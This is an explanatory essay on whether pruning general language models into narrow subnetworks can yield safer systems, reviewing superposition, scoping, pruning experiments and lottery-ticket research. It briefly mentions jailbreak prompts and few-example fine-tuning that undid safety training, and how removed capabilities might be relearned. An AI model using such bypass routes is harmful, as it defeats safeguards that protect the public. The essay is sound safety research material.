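# Could extracting narrow subnetworks from general AI models yield safer, restricted systems?

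## What is an extracted narrow model, and why might it be safer?

An extracted model is made by keeping the parts of a general AI model that one task needs and deleting the rest. The general model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can, as a result, translate, write code, explain chemistry and do much else. The extracted model would do only one of these things. Proponents hope that it would be unable to do the others, including the dangerous ones, because the parts needed for them would be gone. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how trained networks store what they have learned.

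### What there is to cut

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text enters as lists of numbers, one list per token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights. The largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has about 27 billion of them. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody writes grammar rules or chemistry facts into the network or decides where in it they end up.

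*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output number of one of these multiply-and-add steps, and its activation as that number's value for a particular input. Language models arrange their layers into larger blocks. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the model can, for example, link a pronoun to the noun it stands for. Rows of neurons between the attention heads process each token separately. Some models replace each row with many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for every token.

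Extraction means choosing a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight or component. If θ stands for the weights and m for the mask, the original network computes f(x; θ) on an input x and the extracted one computes f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The parts that are kept form a subnetwork, and deleting the rest is called pruning. Developers can prune single weights, which gives finer control but leaves the weight matrices the same size, with zeros where weights were removed. They can also prune whole neurons, attention heads or experts, which makes the model smaller and faster.

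To decide what goes, researchers mostly rely on ablation: switch a part off and see what gets worse. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give a typical recipe. They take a sample of the wanted task (the calibration data) and a measure of error on it, the loss L. For each group of weights g they compute

s(g) = | average of [ L(full network) − L(network without g) ] |

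and then delete groups from the lowest score upwards until the network is as small as they want. Ablating every part of a large model one at a time costs too much, so there they estimate all the scores from a single gradient, which is a straight-line guess at what each deletion would do. Either way the recipe rates parts singly. Two heads that back each other up can both look useless until both are gone.

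Researchers usually report a language model's loss as perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the N actual tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Pruning raises perplexity, and a short period of recovery training on the wanted task reverses part of the increase.

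Extraction is easy to confuse with fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples, which changes its weights but does not remove any. In distillation, developers train a second, usually smaller network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, so it learns the first network's behaviour without having to reuse its weights.

### Superposition

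If each skill had its own neurons, extracting a narrow model would be trivial, as Michaud and colleagues point out, because we could just prune the neurons for the unwanted skills. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input worth keeping track of) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features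 seldom occur together, so they can overlap with little interference.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate a problem for pruning with an example in which two neurons store three colours. Red has activations (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). As long as no more than two colours are present at once, the two activations determine the mixture. But pruning neurons can't produce a model that handles only green, because any choice of neurons that keeps green also keeps blue. The second neuron carries most of green, but it also carries blue with the opposite sign. If only the first neuron is kept, green and blue become indistinguishable because both have an activation of −0.5.

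Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the number of nearly independent directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so any two features need overlap only slightly. However, each feature may be spread across many neurons. Elhage's team said in 2022 that it was unclear how far their toy results carried over to real networks, but later evidence suggests that they do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work that broke the internal states of two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, into overlapping features that people can interpret. Michaud's team cites similar studies in which most features spread over many dimensions. There are other possible reasons for this spread, such as parts of the architecture that do not favour aligning features with neurons, but the reason makes little difference to pruning.

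Even so, skills might be separable. A skill draws on many features, but a network might concentrate the features for French in some places and those for virology in others. Experiments would be needed to show how far networks do this.

### The case for narrowness

*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT who posts as scasper, argued that advanced systems in high-stakes settings should "know what they need to know for the intended application and nothing more." Developers had tried to train bad behaviour out of models and failed. Users got bomb-making instructions out of GPT-4 with clever prompts, and as few as ten fine-tuning examples could undo a model's safety training. In each case the model still had the capability, and somebody found a way round the safeguard. Casper's better argument is probably about failures nobody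 has thought of. Developers cannot test for those or train against them, but a model without capabilities outside its job may well not have those failures.

Casper distinguished two ways to narrow a model's abilities. Active scoping works like a blacklist, where developers name what is dangerous and make the model unlearn it. Passive scoping works like a whitelist, where the model loses whatever its task does not require. Extraction is a form of passive scoping, whose main advantage is that nobody has to draw up a complete list of dangers. Casper expected pruning and distillation on a narrow task to tend to remove other abilities, but noted that nobody had systematically studied them for that purpose. He did not call for all AI to be narrow, since many useful systems need broad abilities.

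*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) addresses a different worry, that advanced AI will be a single agent with open-ended goals. Such an agent would seek resources and protect its own survival because those help with almost any long-term aim. Drexler instead proposed many bounded services, including some that build new services, with general capability belonging to the collection as a whole. His favourite example is translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. Google's translation system at the time had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and optimising such a system further would remove any wider planning as wasted effort.

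Casper and Drexler often agree, but Drexler, unlike Casper, does not want to cut down the translator's knowledge. He thinks a very good translator would need to understand chemistry, history and human motives, and that this is fine as long as its task stays bounded. Bounding the task reasonably addresses the fear of an AI with its own plans, but it does much less to stop a person from misusing the system's knowledge of chemistry.

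The limit on a model's task can also fail. Drexler's translators learned only to translate, from pairs of sentences, but newer ones may be built on a general model. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), users found in February 2026 that the app's Advanced mode would sometimes answer a question instead of translating it, apparently because it ran on a model that follows instructions. The incident was harmless, but a limit set by instructions holds only as far as the model follows them. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with the same weakness, called scoping, in which a model answers the wanted requests and refuses all others. The method worked across three families of models, but it restricts only behaviour, so a scoped model may still have the capabilities that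 an extracted model is supposed to lack.

Michaud and colleagues also hope that narrow systems will have fewer dangerous capabilities, have internal workings that are easier to understand, and be easier to verify. The first follows almost by definition if the model really is narrow. The other two are plausible because a smaller network has fewer parts to examine and a single task has a smaller range of inputs to test. But they assume that an extracted model is narrow in the same way as a purpose-built one. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to how they are built, with a bounded task, defined data and measurable outputs. An extracted model has a bounded task and perhaps measurable outputs, but its weights still come from training on a large part of the internet, so the rest of its safety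 would have to be shown separately.

Narrowing also reduces only one of the things that make AI systems risky, their generality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats risk as rising with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and rates systems that combine all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins and is easy to control. But an extracted model that was superb at finding software flaws would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, even though it was narrow. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) already proposes giving cyber defenders a narrow version of a general model, made by distilling the general model or disrupting its unwanted abilities. It acknowledges that more research is needed to show whether such methods can limit a model while leaving it useful.

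### Retention, removal, durability

Suppose a hospital wants a model that runs on its own computers and translates patient leaflets, but can't help anyone grow a pathogen. A model extracted for this purpose has to pass three separate tests.

Retention means that the extracted model still translates about as well as the general model it came from. Removal means that it cannot help with the pathogen, whatever the wording or language of the request, even if someone hides the request in a text for translation. A medical translator needs the words for "culture" and "incubate" and should be able to put a microbiology textbook into Spanish, but it should not be able to supply steps that are missing from the source text. Even that may be hard to ensure, because Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model can rebuild a removed capability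 by recombining the harmless knowledge it retains. Durability means that the capability stays removed even when someone tries to restore it, for instance by fine-tuning the model on a few virology papers.

Barez and colleagues list similar but separate criteria for evaluating unlearning: side effects on benign abilities, whether forgetting extends to other phrasings of the same material, and resistance to relearning. The first criterion differs for extracted models because they need to keep only a single skill, whereas an unlearned model should keep everything except the dangerous material targeted for removal.

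Published results on compressed or specialised models mostly measure how well the models retain the wanted abilities, which does not show whether other abilities were removed. The pruning score above, for example, averages the loss over translation data only. Two extracted models can therefore get identical scores even if one has lost its virology knowledge and the other has kept all of it. A mask made entirely of ones retains translation perfectly but deletes nothing. Pruning will also keep any part that serves both translation and virology, because translation depends on it. The amount deleted is some evidence of removal, since a network cut to a hundredth of its size cannot hold everything it once did, but a good translation score adds nothing to that evidence.

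A model can become a much better translator while keeping skills that its new training did not cover. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation team fine-tuned Gemma 3 to specialise in translation. On the team's main automatic measure, where lower is better, the largest version improved from 4.04 to 3.09. The 12-billion-weight version scored 3.60, better than the unspecialised model more than twice its size. To preserve general abilities, the team made 30% of the examples in the first training stage general instruction-following data. The models also kept their ability to translate text inside photographs, and the largest improved at it, although the specialist training contained no images. Translation scores would not show whether the skills a model kept included virology.

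Passing the removal test doesn't show that the removal will last either. A capability may only be suppressed, meaning that it no longer shows in the model's answers but the weights still hold most of what it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning have undone unlearning in models built to resist tampering. How much this matters depends on who can access the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers and lets customers send only text can tolerate some suppression. But the hospital's model is a file on a hospital computer, and anyone who copies the file can retrain it.

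## Why extract a narrow model instead of training one from scratch?

Developers rarely build a specialised model by training a small network on narrow data alone, although this is the obvious way to keep out unwanted knowledge. A network trained only on translations, for example, would have no knowledge of virology to remove. Michaud and colleagues point out that most domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models, and that the best models for mathematics or programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking.

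Extracting a narrow model is partly a matter of convenience, since one general model serves many purposes. Michaud's team tested whether some narrow skills are very hard to learn from narrow data, which would be another reason. They then tried to extract narrow networks from broad ones and compared the resources this took with those the alternatives required.

### A task that narrow data could not teach

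In the first experiments, the researchers used an artificial puzzle based on parity so that they could decide exactly which skills depend on which. Given a string of zeros and ones, the network must answer 1 if the number of ones at certain positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The network has to learn from examples which positions count.

The full version, compositional multitask sparse parity, contains several of these tasks, no two of which share a position. Control bits at the front of the string show which tasks are switched on. The answer is the parity of the bits at all the positions belonging to those tasks, whether one is on or several.

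Suppose there are two tasks. Task A depends on positions 1 and 4, task B depends on positions 3 and 6, and the string after the control bits is 101100.

| Control bits | Tasks on | Positions that count | Bits at those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 (even) |
| 01 | B | 3, 6 | 1, 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 11 | A and B | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 (odd) |

The last answer also follows from the two above it, because the composite is 1 exactly when the answers to A and B differ. A network that can already do A and B needs to learn little more to do the composite.

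The main experiment used four simple tasks, each depending on four of 64 positions, so the composite of all four depended on 16. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights). Of the 40, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite alone. None learned it within two billion examples, even though they trained on at least as many composite examples as the first 40 had.

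Parity is so hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, since the sixteenth bit flips the answer half the time. Training works by small improvements, and almost none are available until the network has found all 16. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. With the simple tasks in the mixture, the network can learn four small parities and then combine them, so it never has to find all 16 positions at once. The networks did learn the simple tasks before the composite one. Michaud's team suggests that the first hidden layer computes the four parities and the second combines them.

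If that explanation is right, networks with only one hidden layer should struggle, and to some extent they did. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the composite from the mixture, and they took much longer. Widening the layer to 361 neurons, which gave these networks about as many weights as the two-layer ones, did not help (16 of 40 learned it), so the advantage probably came from depth, not size. But even the one-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than networks trained on the composite alone, so broad data must also help in some way that the explanation does not cover.

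It is unclear how much of this carries over to real skills. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and say they do not know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also note that narrow data is enough in many domains, such as self-driving cars, which do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Parity is also close to the worst case, whereas training a translator can build on partial success, because getting half the words right is better than getting none.

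The broad data in this experiment also covered only the component skills of the wanted task. The result shows that a network may need to learn the parts of a skill before the whole, but not that a translation model needs to learn an unrelated subject such as virology. A developer who knew which skills good translation depends on could include those and leave out the rest. But nobody has such a list for translation or programming, and training on everything is an easy way to make sure the necessary skills are included. That seems a decent practical reason to start from a general model, though better knowledge of how skills depend on each other would weaken it.

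### Keeping one task and losing another

A developer who starts from a general network has to get rid of the rest afterwards. Michaud's team did this with the pruning score described earlier, the change in average loss on the narrow task from deleting a group of weights g. They measured it directly in the parity networks and estimated it from the gradient in larger ones:

ŝ_g = | Σ_{i∈g} (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |

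The term ∂L/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. Deleting the weight sets it to zero, a change of −θᵢ, so multiplying the slope by −θᵢ predicts how much the loss will change.

The researchers trained new two-layer networks on six simple tasks, A to F, each of which depended on three of 18 input positions. The networks also learned two composite tasks, ABC and DEF. The aim was to test whether pruning could remove DEF while keeping ABC.

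This case is easy in one respect. ABC and DEF share no input positions, so the puzzle doesn't require a network to use the same neurons for both. Real skills, such as medical translation and virology, usually overlap much more.

Michaud and colleagues scored every hidden neuron on 2,000 examples of ABC, treating a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias (a constant added to its input) as one group, and pruned the lowest-scoring neurons first. Accuracy on ABC soon fell. They then gave the pruned networks 1,000 steps of recovery training on ABC, and accuracy returned, even in networks that had lost many more neurons than they could spare without this training. Because 1,000 steps are too few to learn ABC from scratch, some of the machinery for it must have survived the pruning.

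The researchers pruned the networks as far as they could while still being able to restore ABC to 98% accuracy. In many of the networks, a little extra training also restored some performance on DEF. This was partly because some neurons had high scores on most tasks, including tasks from both families, so pruning for ABC did not remove them.

The same recipe also gave very different results across five widths and five random seeds, removing DEF robustly in some networks and failing in others. A developer who has extracted one model and found it clean therefore can't assume the next one will be, even with the same data and method, so each would need its own test.

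The team had more success when it reorganised the network before pruning. They continued training on ABC alone, but added a penalty called group lasso to the loss:

R(θ) = Σ_{g∈G} √( Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ² )

Training then minimises E[L] + λR(θ), where E[L] is the average loss, G is the set of all groups and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The square root is the length of one neuron's list of weights, so R is the sum of the neurons' lengths. Two neurons of length 1 add 2 to R. One neuron of length √2 has the same sum of squared weights but adds only about 1.41, so the penalty favours using fewer neurons. It also pushes each neuron towards zero with the same force however short the neuron has become, whereas a penalty on the squared weights would weaken as the weights shrank. Neurons that ABC does not need therefore keep shrinking almost to zero.

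After 10,000 steps of penalised training with λ = 0.001, the network's dense connections had become sparse. Michaud and colleagues scored the neurons again and pruned. They could now delete more neurons without losing ABC, and they could not recover DEF at any level of pruning. That suggests the training had removed most of DEF before they deleted any neurons.

This is the paper's best evidence for extraction, and it is fairly good. If the network had kept the simple tasks D, E and F, it would only have needed to relearn how to combine three values, which should be quick. It did not relearn this quickly, which suggests that it had lost the simple tasks too. Someone with plenty of examples of D, E, F and DEF could presumably still reteach the network all of them, but they could also teach them to a network that had never learned them. The larger doubt is about scale. These networks have two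 hidden layers and learn eight tasks with known boundaries. The penalty may not work as cleanly on a language model, because nobody can list its tasks or say exactly where one ends and another begins.

### The cheapest route to a narrow model

The paper then turns to more natural tasks and to cost. It compares pruning a large network, distilling one and training from scratch as ways to get a small network for one job.

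The first comparison used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. Michaud and colleagues tried four methods:

- training a small network from scratch on even digits;
- distilling the general network into a small one;
- pruning the general network gradually under the group-lasso penalty, by deleting each neuron once its weights had shrunk below a threshold;
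- pruning it all at once by the gradient score, followed by recovery training.

Every method had to reach 97% accuracy. The researchers recorded how many neurons each final network had and how many training images it took to reach that accuracy, and averaged both over ten runs.

For a network of a given size, both kinds of pruning needed fewer images than distillation or training from scratch, and the gap was widest for the larger networks. Aggressive pruning could also reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other two methods could not. Pruning heavily at the start, despite the damage, and then retraining often worked best. The group-lasso version's results depended a lot on how the researchers set it up.

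The second comparison used Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model from Meta with about 1.2 billion weights. The narrow task was predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. When the researchers deleted neurons by the gradient score, the loss rose quickly even with light pruning. Training on Python with a group-lasso penalty for 70,000 steps made the model more tolerant of pruning but slightly worse at Python. Pruning the original model without this penalty and repairing it with recovery training took less compute, so the team did that for the main comparison.

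Using plain pruning followed by recovery training makes sense if the goal is to produce a good Python model efficiently. It is harder to justify for safety, because this method often left DEF recoverable in the parity networks. Group lasso had removed DEF, but it was dropped from the language-model comparison because it was less efficient.

For that comparison, the researchers pruned neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The lightest setting removed half of each, and the heaviest removed 90%. *Narrow AI*, the data release for the paper by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, lists nine comparison networks trained from scratch, with 23 million to 1.6 billion weights. Each trained for 100,000 steps, while the pruned models had 20,000 steps of recovery training. The distilled networks also started from random weights,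 with an eight-billion-weight Llama model as their teacher.

Pruning again did much better than either alternative, reaching a lower loss for a given network size and amount of Python data. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model and most could probably have done better.

Another reason for caution is that the pruned models started with weights Meta had already trained on a huge body of text, which the comparison does not count, while the others started with random weights. The paper cites earlier work in which distillation improved substantially when the student network had some general training first, but the comparison did not include such a student. The experiment is therefore as much a test of pretrained weights as of pruning. The result is still useful in practice, because many good general models are free to download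 and a developer may as well start from one.

But the head start also creates the safety problem. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on Python files can learn only from those files and from a teacher model's probabilities, if one is used. A pruned Llama is ahead because it retains some of what the original learned in Meta's training, which includes Python but may also include unrelated abilities.

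Michaud's team acknowledge that they never tested the digit networks or the language models on anything outside the narrow task. They did not check whether a network pruned for even digits could still tell a 3 from a 5, or could relearn to after a few examples, or whether the pruned Llama could still answer a question about history. The heaviest pruning must have destroyed a lot, but the team did not measure what. In the terms used for the hospital's translator, both comparisons test only retention. The team measured removal only in the parity networks, where plain pruning often failed. They add that their pruning method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

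### Does it matter which parts go?

Another result bears on removal, although the team measured only Python. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B again, this time choosing the neurons and residual dimensions at random instead of by score. The randomly pruned model was worse at first, but recovery training closed the gap. In the run that removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions, the model pruned by score first matched the original Llama after 5,365 steps, at a loss of about 1.3. The randomly pruned model's loss at that point was 1.301.

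Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Llama has no distinct set of Python neurons, or none that their score can find. The second possibility deserves some weight. When they compared the gradient estimate with the effects of real deletions on a batch of Python code, the correlation between the logarithms of the scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions. Choosing residual dimensions by that score is not much better than choosing them at random, so for those dimensions the experiment compared two nearly random selections. Removing half the neurons is also a moderate cut by the paper's standards, and the choice of neurons might matter more at 90%.

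The neuron scores were reasonably accurate, but they also made no lasting difference. So most of the final model's Python ability came from the recovery training, which could start from almost any half of the neurons. The result looks more like a smaller, damaged Llama trained heavily on Python than like the Python part of Llama.

If so, a mask chosen for Python gives little assurance about the model's other abilities. A few thousand steps of training restored Llama's Python ability after a random half of its neurons was removed. Its other abilities may be spread just as widely across its neurons, in which case the same cut could weaken them but leave them recoverable by anyone willing to retrain the model.

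## What do lottery tickets show about the subnetworks inside a network?

If recovery training can turn almost any half of Llama's neurons into a good Python model, a good subnetwork may reveal little about how the original network stored the skill. Work on the lottery-ticket hypothesis has examined this more closely, although it began as an attempt to reduce the compute used in training. By 2018, pruning could delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy. Training the small network from the start would have taken less compute, but when researchers tried this with new random weights, it learned slowly and ended up less accurate.

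### Winning tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the small network could learn well if it started from the same random weights as the large one. Their procedure was:

1. Give a large network random weights, θ₀, and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights closest to zero, typically 20% of those remaining. The mask m records which weights survive.
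4. Reset each surviving weight to its value in θ₀.
5. Train the smaller network, which now starts from m ⊙ θ₀, and either stop or go back to step 3.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so about 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after 15. The procedure discards the trained values after each round and carries only the mask forward.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that read handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, the network reached its lowest error on held-back examples 38% sooner than the full network. With only 3.6%, it was still as accurate as the full network. The starting values mattered as well as the mask. When the researchers kept the mask but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to fall below the full network's when about 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the original values.

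The lottery-ticket hypothesis is that any large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone to match the accuracy of the trained full network, in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called these subnetworks winning tickets because their random starting weights were a lucky draw. They also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training such a subnetwork, but did not test this.

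After step 4, a winning ticket is a set of random weights that cannot read digits until someone trains it again, so it is not an extracted skill. It shows that a small network can learn the task, but not that the trained network kept its digit-reading in those weights.

The procedure also became less reliable as networks grew. For two deeper image networks, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets only after lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) or raising it gradually at the start. In still larger networks, resetting the surviving weights to their initial values did not work, so researchers reset them to their values from an early training step. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) report in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* that subnetworks reset to a point before this step did no better than randomly pruned ones. In large networks, then,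 a good ticket depends partly on early training of the whole network, not only on lucky initial weights.

Recent work has mostly confirmed the effect without making it very useful. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis broadly holds but has not led to a practical method, because researchers have made little progress in identifying tickets before training. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes the repeated training as computationally demanding. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) asked what a winning ticket preserves. In their small artificial networks, retraining often put the same feature in a different place. They suggest that the particular weights matter less than whether the ticket preserves a range of suitable places for features,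 close to where training will put them and with little interference between them.

### Good, random and bad subnetworks of BERT

Extraction starts from a trained network, so tests on pretrained models are more relevant. Two studies from 2020 used BERT, a language model from Google with 110 million weights. Developers first train BERT to fill in missing words, then fine-tune it for a particular task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

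Chen and colleagues ran the lottery-ticket procedure on BERT, starting from its pretrained weights. They deleted between 40% and 90% of the weights, depending on the task, and still matched the full model after fine-tuning. Both the choice of weights and their pretrained values mattered a lot. On the sentence-pair task just mentioned, with 70% of the weights deleted, the winning ticket scored 82.6% and the full model 82.4%. A random subnetwork of the same size, with its pretrained weights, scored 67.5%, and the winning ticket with random weights scored 61.0%.

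Chen's team tested whether each task has its own part of BERT by taking the mask for one task, fine-tuning the resulting subnetwork on another, and comparing it with the subnetwork found for that second task. Only three of the 11 tasks had masks that matched the other task's own subnetwork in more than two cases. But when a drop of 2.5 percentage points was allowed, seven of the masks worked for at least half of the other tasks. Similar tasks did not seem to share masks more readily than dissimilar ones. Masks from tasks with more training data tended to transfer better, which is hard to explain if a mask picks out the parts that a particular skill needs.

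The mask for BERT's original task, filling in missing words, transferred best. With 70% of the weights deleted, the subnetwork did as well on every other task as the subnetwork found for that task. The amount deleted is therefore poor evidence that a capability has been removed, because a 70% cut can leave most of a model's general ability to learn new tasks intact.

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) also tried deleting whole attention heads and the rows of neurons between them. For each of nine tasks, they found a "good" subnetwork that kept at least 90% of the full model's performance. They then made two other kinds of subnetwork of the same size: random ones, and "bad" ones built from the parts that pruning had removed, plus randomly chosen parts of the rest if more were needed. They reset all three kinds to BERT's pretrained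 weights and fine-tuned them.

With whole heads and rows, the random subnetworks mostly did about as well as the good ones. The bad ones did worse, but they were still comparable to older language networks:

| Network after training on each task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 0.42 |
| Bad subnetwork, pruned by single weights | 0.51 |
| BERT with random weights, pruned at random | 0.52 |
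| Older recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | 0.66 |
| Bad subnetwork, pruned by heads and rows | 0.67 |

The good subnetworks also changed from run to run. Prasanna's team repeated the pruning five times for each task, changing only the random starting weights of a small final layer. Agreement between runs about which heads survived was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had low importance scores, so pruning could have removed any of them with about equal success. A head's survival is therefore weak evidence that the task depends on it.

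The two studies differ mainly because of what they pruned. The choice of mask matters a great deal when researchers delete single weights, as Chen's team did, but much less when they delete larger parts, at least if they fine-tune afterwards. Michaud and colleagues' random pruning of Llama fits this pattern, since they removed whole neurons. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) similarly finds that pretrained language models contain many sparse subnetworks suitable for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that a large enough random subset of the weights reliably provides one.

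### Training by deletion

The subnetworks described so far all needed some training of their weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* that a mask can be enough. They took a large image network with random weights and, without changing any of them, searched for a subnetwork that could recognise photographs.

The edge-popup method gives each weight a score. At each step, the network runs with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and the method adjusts the scores in the direction that should reduce the error. A weight that is switched off can be switched back on if its score rises enough. The method uses ordinary gradient descent, but it changes the scores instead of the weights.

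On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best subnetwork kept 30% of a random network's 69 million weights and classified 73.3% of the images correctly. An ordinary trained network of about the same size as the subnetwork also scored 73.3%. Training the whole network in the usual way gave 78.1%. Within each layer, the subnetwork's weights differed only in their signs, which were random, so nearly everything it had learned about photographs must have been in the mask, the choice of which weights to keep.

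The strong lottery-ticket hypothesis is the claim that large random networks contain subnetworks like this. Ramanujan's team gave an intuitive argument for it. If each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of being good, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good is roughly (1 − q)^S. This chance shrinks as the network gets wider because S grows enormously.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this into a theorem by building the subnetwork piece by piece. Suppose a trained network multiplies an input x by 0.6. The random network has many two-step routes, each of which multiplies x by a random number a, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by another random number b. For positive x, a route with a = 0.75 and b = 0.8 gives 0.6x. For negative x, a route with a = −0.67 and b = −0.9 gives almost exactly 0.6x. The mask keeps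 these two routes and deletes the others. In general, with σ(z) = max(z, 0), the construction uses the identity

wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx)

and looks for one route to imitate each term. If the random network is wide enough, it almost certainly contains suitable routes for every weight in the trained network. Each trained layer takes two random layers to copy, so the random network must be twice as deep. The theorem covers any target network of this kind whose weights are not too large, and the subnetwork can match its output as closely as anyone likes.

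The original proof needed a very wide random network. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), later work cut the extra width to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extended the proof to attention and to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Finding the subnetwork is a separate problem, and Malach's team showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find the best one. The same is true of finding the best weights. In practice, both searches often work well. *Double-Scoring* (2026) modifies edge-popup to find strong tickets reliably, with about as much computation as ordinary training.

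### How much a mask can store

A simple count shows how a mask can hold so much. The number of ways to keep 500 of 1,000 weights is about 10²⁹⁹, so a choice among them can carry

log₂ C(1000, 500) ≈ 995 bits,

or almost one bit per weight. Keeping 100 of the 1,000 allows about 464 bits. Ramanujan's team used the same reasoning to explain why their subnetworks did best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where there are most masks to choose from. By this count, their ImageNet mask could carry about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes.

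These figures are upper limits, and how much of that capacity a mask uses depends on the method used to find it. A long search guided by many labelled examples can add a lot of new information to the mask. Ranking the weights once by importance, as Michaud's team did, can add much less, although recovery training can then add new information to the weights themselves.

The size of the parts that a mask keeps or deletes also matters. A layer with 1,000 neurons, each with 1,000 incoming weights, has a million weights, so a mask over the weights can carry up to a million bits, while a mask over the neurons can carry only 1,000. Malach and colleagues proved that in a random network with one hidden layer, deleting whole neurons is far less powerful than deleting single weights and cannot efficiently imitate even one trained neuron. A mask over whole neurons or heads that works without any further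 training is therefore better evidence about the original network than a mask over single weights.

This is a problem for extraction because someone could find a good French subnetwork in a model that had no French module, or even in one that had never seen French. The subnetwork's ability in French would have come from the search for the mask.

### Learned masks as a test for modules

Researchers use learned masks to test whether networks divide their work into modules, and some use them to look for circuits. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on one part of the task. Each weight i had a score lᵢ, and the mask kept it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), initially 0.9. Training the mask minimised the error on the chosen part plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which led the mask to drop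 weights that this part did not need. They could also invert the finished mask to delete the supposed module and keep everything else.

Networks trained to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, learned addition twice, in largely different weights. With the mask for the first pair, a simple feedforward network got 100% of the first sums right and about 1% of the second. With that mask inverted, it got 20% of the first and 94% of the second. A recurrent network separated the two more cleanly, getting 2% of the first and 100% of the second with the inverted mask.

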